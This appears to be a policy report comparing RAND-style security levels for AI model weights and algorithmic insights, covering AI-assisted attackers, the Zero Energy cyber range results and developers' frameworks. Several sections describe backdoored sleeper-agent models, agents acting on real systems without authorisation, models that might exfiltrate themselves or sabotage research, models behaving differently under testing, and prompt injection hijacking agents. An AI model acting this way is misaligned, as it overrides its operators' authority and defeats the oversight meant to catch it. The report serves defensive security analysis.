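The 2026 report is also harder to check than RAND's 2024 report, which printed its scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their scores in general terms but don't print them, though they refer readers to an appendix for the full results.

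### Why output limits don't protect a sentence

Weights are easier to guard than insights partly because weight files are so large. A 500-word description of an insight is about three kilobytes. For a one-terabyte model at SL4, RAND suggests a cap of 50 gigabytes a year, a rate at which that description could leave in about two seconds, and a researcher could also memorise it.

A developer also can't keep all its insights on a few servers, as it can with weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations. They rely instead on compartmentalisation, which means dividing insights into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need.

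Compartmentalizing insights makes each leak less damaging, even if it doesn't make leaks rarer. Suppose a developer has 20 important insights and 200 researchers, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking everything they know. If every researcher knows every insight, there is a 98% chance that all 20 leak. If the developer instead forms 20 teams of ten, each knowing a different insight, the chance of at least one leak is still 98%. But each insight has only an 18% chance of leaking, and on average fewer than four of the 20 do.

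The calculation overstates how much compartments help, because somebody has to combine the insights to train a model. Those people may know many of the insights, which makes them the most attractive targets. RAND acknowledges that the need to combine insights makes strict separation particularly hard in AI research.

### One training recipe from ISL2 to ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional company that has developed a training recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors' recipes to reach a given level of capability. A researcher on the data team wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data, so that her team can decide which data to prioritise.

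At ISL1, the company has ordinary protections, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, but any employee can read any algorithmic insight, including the training team's whole recipe. A thief who steals one employee's login can therefore read the recipe too.

At ISL2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary. A thief who takes over her account now gets only the summary, not the recipe. The company relies on managers to share only what people need. It also encrypts every device that stores insights, restricts browser extensions, trains staff to recognise spies, and promptly removes the access of people who leave. RAND expects these measures to cost little and thinks many developers may already have them. The main drawback for the researcher is a short wait and less detail than she might have liked.

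ISL3 replaces the managers' discretion with formal compartments. Each has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software blocks everyone else. For example, if someone in another compartment requests information from the training team, a team member writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. The system raises an alert if the two compartments have never exchanged information. An insider who tried to collect secrets from several teams would leave a trail of such requests.

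Staff start to notice the restrictions at this level. They can't use their own devices for AI research or plug in USB drives, and the company limits copying and screenshots. It also screens new employees, checks desks and devices at random, and uses software to look for unusual behaviour. RAND compares these measures to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

At ISL4, two authorised people have to approve the researcher's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique marker that would identify her if the copy leaked. Her computer also tracks any document she creates from the summary and applies the same restrictions to it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who controls all the data team's servers still can't decrypt the training team's files.

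The burden on staff is much heavier. They have no Wi-Fi in secure buildings and can work remotely only from a few approved locations. They need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and may be searched when they leave. They also can't use an outside company's cloud-based AI coding assistant, although a frontier developer could run its own model instead. The company also needs shielded and soundproofed rooms, which take a long time to build.

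At ISL5, the two teams work in separate, isolated buildings, and the researcher doesn't know who is on the training team. Administrators who can't see the technical content pass on her request. Two members of the training team write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. Each of the most sensitive compartments has its own staff, and anyone who transfers to another compartment may have to wait before starting.

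At ISL5, nobody can work on insights remotely, and the company may require staff to live on site. It also buys equipment for different compartments through different suppliers. Building the facilities and arranging the clearances can take years and may need the government's help. The benchmark limits access to people cleared by a single country, or vetted in an equivalent way, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. AI companies rely heavily on foreign staff, so this would greatly hinder their work.

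The example assumes that the summary is safe to share. But how a recipe's efficiency depends on its data could itself be a valuable insight, since RAND's definition includes strategies for choosing data. The shorter an insight is, the harder it is to summarize usefully without giving it away. The markers at ISL4 are also limited, because they can identify the source of a copied document but not a person who repeats its contents from memory.

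Experts broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels, those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielding and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Few experts disputed the need for security or that some measures would hurt productivity. They disagreed about whether the added security justified the lost productivity, which depends on how valuable the insight is.

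### Can a company combine WSL4 with ISL2?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that each ISL includes the measures of the WSL with the same number, so a company at ISL2 also needs everything in WSL2. They also write that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The two statements are compatible. The weight levels are cumulative, so a company at WSL4 has already met WSL2 and only has to add the insight measures of ISL1 and ISL2 to reach ISL2. But a company can't combine WSL2 with ISL4, because ISL4 includes WSL4. Read literally, the rule allows the 15 of 25 possible combinations in which the weight level is at least as high as the insight level.

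The restriction makes sense because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a company that guards its weights poorly could also lose insights. But the rule is awkward for a developer that publishes its weights and keeps its training recipe secret. It would need WSL3 measures to claim ISL3, even though it has no reason to protect the published weights.

Such a developer could apply the WSL3 measures to the systems that hold its recipe instead. RAND says it adapted inherited measures where necessary, which supports this reading. But some measures, such as keeping weights on a few central servers, can't apply unchanged to something that researchers carry in their heads. A developer that claims an ISL would need to explain how it has interpreted the weight measures.

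RAND's rules allow WSL4 with ISL2, but this combination may be a poor choice. A company that used it could stop most standard state operations against its weights, but a state could probably still steal its training recipe. If that state had enough data, engineers and computing power, it could train a similar model without the weights. The combination makes more sense if the likely thieves can't afford to train a model, or if the recipe will soon be out of date.

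RAND now uses "SL" for both ladders. Developers' existing promises of SL3 or SL4 refer to weights, but a company that makes a new promise should say which ladder it means.

### What a stolen insight is worth

A thief can run a stolen model immediately and adapt it without doing any research. Stolen insights have to be implemented first, but the thief can then apply them to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think that some insights are, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

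RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A technique that halved it again would be worth roughly eight months of average progress. For a company planning a $200 million training run, such a technique might save $100 million, and more on later runs. But if everyone else discovered the technique three months after the theft, the thief would have only a three-month head start.

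The value of a stolen insight also depends on who steals it. A small criminal group can't use a better recipe for frontier training but could sell it to someone who can. Post-training and inference techniques are more widely useful because they often need little computing power. A small team could use them to improve a model that anyone can download. These techniques might matter more for terrorism, and recipes for large training runs more for competition between states.

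RAND cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how insights can make up for a lack of hardware. DeepSeek's models rivalled leading US models on several benchmarks with far less computing power. The example shows that good algorithms are valuable, but not how much a thief would gain by stealing them. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for its final training run also excludes earlier research and experiments, and RAND notes that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

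Letting some insights spread could do a lot of good, as with a technique that improves medical reasoning, but spreading one that makes weapons easier to build could do a lot of harm. Many insights make AI more capable in general, and RAND calls the question of whether society benefits from spreading them "highly contested". Its example of a valuable secret is RLHF before it was published. A thief would have gained a lasting commercial advantage, but RLHF also helps developers make models behave as intended, so there was a good argument for sharing it.

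RAND takes no position on which insights to protect. It suggests considering what harm an insight could enable and how soon others would discover it, but it offers no hazard scale or mapping to the ISLs. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks don't fill this gap, because they classify models rather than insights. If a model crosses a threshold for automated research, its developer still has to decide which of the hundreds of techniques used to build it need ISL4 and which could be safely published.

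### Tampering with a model

Both ladders are about keeping secrets, but an attacker may want to change a model rather than copy it. A hidden change could be particularly dangerous in a model that a government uses for intelligence analysis or military operations. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, argues that protection against unauthorised changes gets too little attention. By comparison, weight security gets some attention, and companies already have commercial reasons to keep their services running.

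Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment that shows how hard such changes can be to remove. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training later failed to remove the behaviour.

Weight security helps against some tampering. For example, requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code makes both theft and sabotage harder. But output limits don't prevent tampering, because a saboteur doesn't need to extract anything. An attacker who plants corrupted documents in the training data may never need access to the weights.

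Google DeepMind and the SL5 Task Force both aim to prevent tampering as well as theft. But when Google recommends SL4 for a model, it doesn't specify how hard the model should be to alter. California's SB 53 also covers unauthorised modification without specifying how hard it should be.

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out measures against tampering, but only for the top level, so it doesn't help a developer describe moderate protection.

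### Training data

Neither ladder covers raw datasets, though the insight levels cover methods for selecting and cleaning data. A developer could therefore protect its method for choosing data at ISL4 while the finished dataset had no assigned security level.

The theft of a training dataset matters little if anyone can collect the same web pages, but it matters more if the developer has paid experts to write examples or has collected data that nobody else has. A competitor could train on such a dataset without knowing how the developer made it, and could also work out some of the selection method by comparing the dataset with its public sources.

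A full dataset is easier to defend than most insights because it is larger. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, and limits on outgoing data could slow the theft of a dataset that size. They would help less with a small, carefully chosen set of post-training examples.

The SL5 standard lists inputs, which would include training data, among the assets it protects. Its stated reason is that attackers could use inputs to poison a model or plant a backdoor. Keeping a dataset secret is a different task that screening incoming data doesn't help with.

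### Keeping a model running

An attacker could also delete a developer's weights or disable its data centre. Neither ladder grades protection against this, and their highest levels may make outages worse, because a developer at ISL5 or WSL5 can't make exceptions to the rules even when critical systems fail.

That is a reasonable choice for a company that fears theft more than lost revenue. A government that relied on a model to defend its networks might choose differently, because an outage during an attack could be as damaging as a leak. More copies of the weights would make the model harder to destroy but give thieves more targets. A higher RAND level therefore doesn't mean better security in every respect.

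Thiergart and colleagues name availability as an objective, so a developer that follows the SL5 standard has to deal with this conflict. Google's stated security goals are narrower, covering theft and unauthorised changes.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without stealing any files. In model distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy has different weights but may behave in much the same way.

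RAND's position on distillation is not entirely clear. In 2024, RAND included "mimicry" of weights in its scope and listed distillation among its 38 attack vectors. But it excluded the misuse of legitimate access to a model, which is how a competitor would normally collect the model's answers for distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention distillation as a useful training technique but leave it off their list of attacks. Their list does include model extraction, which targets the actual weights.

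Limits on outgoing data can't easily stop distillation. A million answers of 500 words each would be about three gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what Nevo estimated ChatGPT sent out in a day in 2024. An imitator also wants the same answers as a paying customer, so the developer can't block those answers without harming its business. The developer can look for accounts that send suspiciously many queries, but the imitator can spread its queries over many accounts.

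Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect, because competitors could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. Their SL5 Network has no public service, so an outsider would first have to steal the outputs. But if the developer also sells access to the same model from an ordinary data centre, competitors can buy outputs there.

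## AI-assisted attackers and AI systems as insiders

In 2024, RAND described five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they have. AI models can now do some of the work that RAND assumed people would do. As a result, more attackers can carry out strong attacks, and the models working on a developer's own network are a new kind of insider.

### More attackers in each class

RAND defines each class of operation by comparison. OC3, for example, covers operations about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. Two people with a good AI model belong in OC3 if they can do what those ten could. The definition still holds when attackers use AI, but the number of attackers who meet it changes.

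Suppose 50 groups want a developer's weights: 40 in OC2, eight in OC3 and two in OC4. A system at SL3 should stop 48 of them. If AI then raises 20 of the OC2 groups to OC3 and four of the original OC3 groups to OC4, the same system should stop only 44, although it is still at SL3. The number that a system at SL2 should stop would fall further, from 40 to 20.

This assumes that RAND's ten professionals have the tools of 2024. If they have current tools instead, OC3 attacks get stronger every year, and a developer has to keep improving its defences just to stay at SL3. Developers need better security in both cases, but keeping the 2024 tools in the definition makes promises easier to compare, because "SL3" then means the same in a 2025 policy as in a 2027 one.

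AI can replace skilled people and save time, but it can't give a gang a state's legal cover or access that took decades to build. An AI-assisted gang might therefore hack as well as an OC4 operation but still be unable to place an agent inside a developer, so it doesn't fit RAND's single ranking of attackers.

Real attackers have so far used AI mostly for familiar attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Widely available hacking software and cheap open models have made these attacks cheaper and faster, but the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

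### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has stronger evidence of what AI can do without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own.

The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company, and the NCSC helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI deliberately built a weak route into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

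| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded only half the time would have less than a one-in-4,000 chance of succeeding in all 12. AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

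The test was easier than a real theft in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest updates.

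A larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced better results. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

The lack of a security team is probably the most important limitation of AISI's test, because it meant the test did not measure how well GPT-6 Astra evades detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, the security company run by RAND co-author Dan Lahav, gave the model 100% for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evading detection, almost no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

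Zero Energy also falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2, which calls for qualified security staff on call at all hours. The models' task was to take control of a network, which is easier than getting a terabyte of weights past SL3's output limits. The test therefore doesn't show that a developer at SL3 would lose its weights.

### What $168 buys

RAND's OC1 attacker can spend up to $1,000, enough for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. The OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for 59 runs, and the OC3 budget of $1 million for nearly 6,000. An OC1 attacker also has several days, and the median run took less than a day.

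The price of using a model is therefore unlikely to keep weak attackers from attempting such an intrusion. That doesn't make it an OC1 operation, because RAND's budgets cover a whole operation, while the $168 covers only the use of the model from a favourable starting position. A real thief would also have to get in, avoid the security team, find the weights and copy them out. The $168 also excludes OpenAI's spending on developing the model, much as RAND's budgets exclude tools that a state already owns. To find the right class, AISI would need to know how large a human team would do equally well, but it compared the models only with one another.

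Low prices also let a single attacker try repeatedly. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, an attacker who spent $10,000 on 59 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts can alert the defenders only if someone is monitoring for them.

An attacker also needs a model that will carry out their requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can avoid such refusals by using open-weight models. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the best of these matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks, but were further behind on cyber ranges. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027. Attackers could then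 download a model much like the ones AISI tested with safeguards off.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that AI can find flaws before attackers do, write and test fixes, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old software in safer languages.

The NCSC's chief executive said in November that major suppliers were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would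 have made anyway.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. He also expects automated defences to struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if its AI agent breaks something on the victim's network, whereas a company has to deal with the damage if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong server.

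Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their newest models months before attackers can download anything similar. Some of RAND's measures, such as a cable that can carry only 50 gigabytes a year, also work equally well against attackers of any skill. Measures that rely on attackers not finding a flaw now look weaker, because AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find. RAND had not included zero-day discovery among the attack methods it expected to change very rapidly.

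### Mappings that assume weak thieves

Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for the weapons threshold partly because the people a weapons-capable model would help most are unlikely to match an OC3 group at stealing weights. But such people might now use one AI model to help steal another.

How much this matters depends on which abilities spread first. Suppose a developer finishes a weapons-capable model in January, and open models are five months behind. By June, thieves can use open models that hack as well as January's best models. If those open models have also caught up on weapons, nobody needs to steal the developer's model. Google's reasoning is least reliable if the open models were trained without dangerous biology data, because the developer's weights are then still worth stealing and weak groups have better tools for stealing them.

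Level 2+ already includes measures against well-resourced criminals, so Google may not need to raise it. But whether weak actors can carry out OC3 operations depends on their tools, and Google published its current framework in April 2026, seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's argument for the cyber threshold depends more directly on AI, because Google expects automated defence to limit the damage from a theft. The surge in fixes supports this expectation, but Chismon's assessment counts against it.

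Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a similar weakness because it excludes about ten non-state groups that can build new attacks from unknown flaws. If models like Astra give many more groups that ability, the exclusion may cover far more than ten.

### When the insider is an AI system

Insider risk combines authorised access with actions that cause damage, intentionally or not. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI, applies this description to AI models. An AI agent that writes a developer's code or runs its experiments already has authorised access. It might cause damage because its aims differ from its developer's, an outsider has manipulated it, or it has misunderstood its task.

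In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted against real systems in ways their operators had not authorised, and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. AISI had a similar incident with its own agents. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. Testers often tell agents in such tests to hack something, so the incidents are better evidence of weak containment than of models trying to escape.

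A model can't read its own weights by default. It receives text and produces text, while other software runs the calculations. To copy its weights, an agent would need permissions or tools that give it access to the weight files, or a security flaw it could exploit to reach them. Developers can withhold permissions, but they can't easily rule out undiscovered flaws.

An AI agent on a developer's network could have both an insider's access and a crime syndicate's skill, a combination that few human attackers in OC3 have. The setup error in Zero Energy makes the test more relevant here, because an AI agent working inside a company also starts with access that an outsider lacks.

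RAND wrote its SL3 measures for human insiders, and they don't all work as well against AI agents.

| SL3 measure | Against an employee | Against an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background checks | Can reveal past misconduct or foreign ties | The developer has to test the model's behaviour instead, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test |
| Approval by a second person | Helps if the two people are independent | Adds little if the approver is a copy of the same model |
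| Limits on outgoing data | Rarely need to restrict what a person can read | Still work, but large numbers of agents may use up the allowance on legitimate tasks |
| A ban on storage devices | Stops staff from carrying out a copy | Makes no difference unless the agent can persuade a person to help |

The problem with copies also affects Nevo's calculation, which gave a 64% chance of at least one theft by 50 employees who act independently and each pose a 2% risk. For 50 identical copies of a model, each with the same risk, the chance might stay close to 2%, but if one copy proved untrustworthy, the others probably would too. Checks that rely on one copy to catch another could then all fail.

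Outsiders may also take over an AI agent. Meserole warns about agents that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, wait for such an agent to read it, and gain an insider's access without bribing anyone. Developers can reduce the risk by never giving one agent all three abilities, though this makes agents less useful. Because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, a developer that relies heavily on AI agents could meet SL2 without addressing this threat.

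Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as the best available reference for models that might copy themselves out of its systems, although the levels were not designed for that danger. It addresses much of the danger through measures that the recommended SL3 or SL4 does not reflect: limits on what models can do, monitoring, and audits for high-risk internal uses.

In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out "a distinct form of insider threat". They think defences against states will also cover much of this threat, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions. They are probably right about weight enclaves and bandwidth limits, which restrict both people and software, but staff vetting, another major part of the standard, applies only to people.

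### Updating the ladder

RAND kept its attacker classes unchanged in its July 2026 report, but it held the workshop for that report almost a year before any model completed even AISI's earlier, weakly defended cyber range. The NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and RAND's scores date from 2024.

RAND could keep its definitions unchanged, so that old and new commitments remain comparable, and update its advice on which attackers have the capabilities of each class. If some criminal gangs can now do what once took an OC4 operation, developers need to know that SL3 may not stop them. RAND would also have to revise its recommended security measures as attack methods change, and add measures against AI systems acting as insiders.

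Testers could check which teams reach each class by having human teams and smaller, AI-assisted teams attack the same cyber range. If three people with a model did as well as ten professionals without one, they would count as OC3 for that task. AISI didn't measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, and Meserole has called for more studies of this kind. A full OC3 trial could take ten professionals several months and cost up to $1 million, so most tests would have to use shorter tasks. Only a government could practically run trials at OC4 or OC5.

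Governments already have much of the necessary expertise. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The NCSC publishes forecasts of AI-enabled threats, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028. The Frontier Model Forum shares threat information among developers, but its members would have to pay for any stricter measures it recommended. Government testers could therefore estimate who can reach each class, and RAND could use their estimates to revise its measures. Developers would then decide whether their capability thresholds need higher security levels.

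Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A yearly review may be too slow on its own, since models went from completing AISI's earlier range to solving Zero Energy in about seven months. Developers could also agree to review their required security levels whenever a model that anyone can download solves a range as hard as Zero Energy.

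## Comparing developers on a common scale

RAND wanted outsiders to be able to judge a company's security without seeing its defences. That requires companies to describe their security in RAND's terms, and most don't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the frameworks of twelve AI companies. Every framework except Naver's covers weight security. At the time, only Google DeepMind assigned numbered RAND levels to capabilities. Anthropic began recommending SL4 two months later.

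### How the other companies describe weight security

The remaining nine companies cite RAND without giving a level, name the attackers they want to stop, or describe measures without naming attackers. The table uses the texts METR quoted in December 2025.

| Approach | Company | What it says about protecting weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cites RAND's report | Magic | Once its models are proficient at dangerous tasks, theft will be "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors" |
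| Names attackers | Microsoft | High-risk models get protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", and critical-risk models get the strongest safeguards |
| Names attackers | G42 | Four levels of its own, with state-backed thieves included from level 2 upwards |
| Names attackers | xAI | Its security is sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" |
| Describes measures | OpenAI | A list of required practices for models at its High threshold |
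| Describes measures | Amazon | Measures against unauthorised access to weights at critical thresholds, plus an account of current practice, such as encryption and hardware login tokens |
| Describes measures | Meta | Access for a core research team at high risk and a few experts at critical risk, with protection against hacking |
| Describes measures | NVIDIA | Access at first only for essential staff, with "rigorous security protocols" |
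| Describes measures | Cohere | The same core controls for all its systems, with stricter limits on access to unreleased weights |

Magic's wording suggests something like SL3 now and SL4 later, with no date for SL4 beyond "eventually". xAI's "motivated non-state actor" could be a hobbyist, a crime syndicate with $1 million or a disgruntled employee, so the phrase could correspond to anything from SL1 to SL3.

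Meta promises to protect models it rates as critical risk only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Two companies with equally dangerous models could both keep that promise with very different levels of protection, because one could afford more.

G42's level numbers are the easiest to misread. G42 requires its level 2 for models that cross its biological or cyber threshold, and says this level should make it "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored organisation could get the weights. Taken literally, that is at least RAND's SL4, but G42 may not have meant it that way, because it also calls level 2 "intermediate safeguards". Levels 3 and 4 are both meant to resist concerted attempts with state support, so the type of attacker doesn't explain why level 4 is higher. Only the description of level 3 mentions algorithmic secrets.

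### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the main alternative to the two frameworks that use RAND levels. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

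A model that reaches High in any category needs security controls that meet OpenAI's "High standard". For AI self-improvement, these controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires at that threshold. The standard is a list of practices against "external and internal adversaries":

- threat models that the company reviews regularly
- several layers of defence, including encryption, separated networks and physical security
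- access only for staff who need it, using multi-factor authentication and company-managed devices
- security reviews of code, checks on suppliers, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
- constant monitoring, with staff on call at all hours, and simulated attacks
- audits by outside firms, with a public summary of the findings

OpenAI says these practices align with established frameworks such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 Task Force also builds on. Outsiders can infer little from this about how strong OpenAI's security is, because companies with very different security needs use the same catalogue.

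By April 2025, OpenAI hadn't written a security standard for Critical models, but it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is more explicit than Google's current framework, which doesn't specify what happens if a model fails its security conditions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

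The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. If "safeguards" includes security controls here, as it does elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI would need to compare its security with a competitor's, and the framework includes no scale for doing so.

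### What happened when a model reached Critical

GPT-6 Astra was a test of the halting rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI announced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

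On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later and listed stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists enhanced access controls for the checkpoints.

OpenAI strengthened its security and delayed some work. But it describes the new controls without saying which attackers they should stop, so readers can't tell whether Astra's weights are protected against a crime syndicate or a state. OpenAI calls the controls "enhanced," but outsiders can't see the older ones it is comparing them with, and encryption was already part of both its High standard and RAND's SL1.

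OpenAI also gives little attention to theft in its account of how Astra could cause severe cyber harm. It names two routes, which are malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. It describes trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limited access as safeguards against malicious users, but someone who had stolen the weights could bypass all of these.

OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, identified the unspecified response to Critical models as a gap. The new version could fill this gap by naming the attackers that security for a Critical model should stop.

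OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers weights in more detail. It explains how the company meets California's law and the EU code of practice, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document lists approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, limits on the rate of access, screening of staff and contractors, and restricted outgoing connections for running models. It also sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers, but doesn't link the security measures to them. The EU's AI Office may know more, since the published document only summarizes what the code requires.

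### Translating Microsoft and OpenAI into RAND levels

Microsoft's aim of protecting high-risk models from "most cybercrime groups" sounds like SL3, since RAND's OC3 class consists of crime syndicates and insiders. But whether it requires SL3 depends on which groups Microsoft is counting. Suppose 100 groups want its weights, and 70 of them can mount only OC2 operations while 30 can mount OC3 operations. A system that stops only the first 70 stops most cybercrime groups but is still at SL2.

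The term "insider threats" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers threats from employees, except those with access to the systems that process the weights. Microsoft doesn't say whether it makes the same exception. It limits access to weights mainly to core research, safety and security teams, which could still be many people. The safeguards it lists as examples for high-risk models also include encryption, layered defences and simulated theft attempts, but not the restricted interfaces that RAND expects at SL3.

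Microsoft presents these measures as examples, so its stated aim should probably count for more than the measures do. On that basis, SL3 is the best match, and SL2 is a reasonable stricter reading. For critical-risk models, Microsoft says the requirements will "likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth. Google equated similar workstations with SL4 in 2024, and RAND puts hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. But Microsoft doesn't specify which attackers these requirements should stop, and it says the necessary security practices still need work.

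OpenAI lists security measures without a clear aim, so placing it on the common scale means translating in the opposite direction, from measures to a security level. Its entry in the table combines the High standard with the 2026 document.

| OpenAI's measure | Nearest RAND level | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff on call at all hours | SL2 | Little, since RAND lists almost the same measure |
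| Outside tests and simulated attacks | SL2 | It would be SL3 if an elite outside team started with employee logins |
| Several layers of defence | SL1 or SL2 | It would be SL3 if two layers could each protect the weights after every other layer had failed |
| Several people approve changes to critical infrastructure | SL3 | It would be lower if "critical infrastructure" left out some of the code that can reach the weights |
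| Limits on the rate of access to weights | SL3 | It would be lower if staff could still copy the whole file within weeks |
| Staff screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour | SL3 | It would be lower if the company screened people only when hiring them |

OpenAI's published requirements could be rated SL2 or SL3, and SL3 is meant to stop attackers with 100 times the budget. Read strictly, the requirements only reach SL2, because a system needs every protection RAND considers necessary for SL3 and OpenAI doesn't say, for example, how many copies of the weights it keeps. They could be rated SL3 if read more generously, because OpenAI aims to stop internal adversaries and several of its measures resemble RAND's.

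The translations can't show which company has promised more, because Microsoft commits to a result but gives few details of how it will achieve it, and OpenAI commits to a set of practices without saying what result to expect.

### One danger under six frameworks

Companies also apply their security levels to different capabilities, so even perfect translations would not make the levels fully comparable. The next table focuses on a danger that most companies cover, which is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

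| Company | Who the model must be able to help | Security | Nearest RAND level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | 2+ | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | ASL-3 or better | Between SL2 and SL3 |
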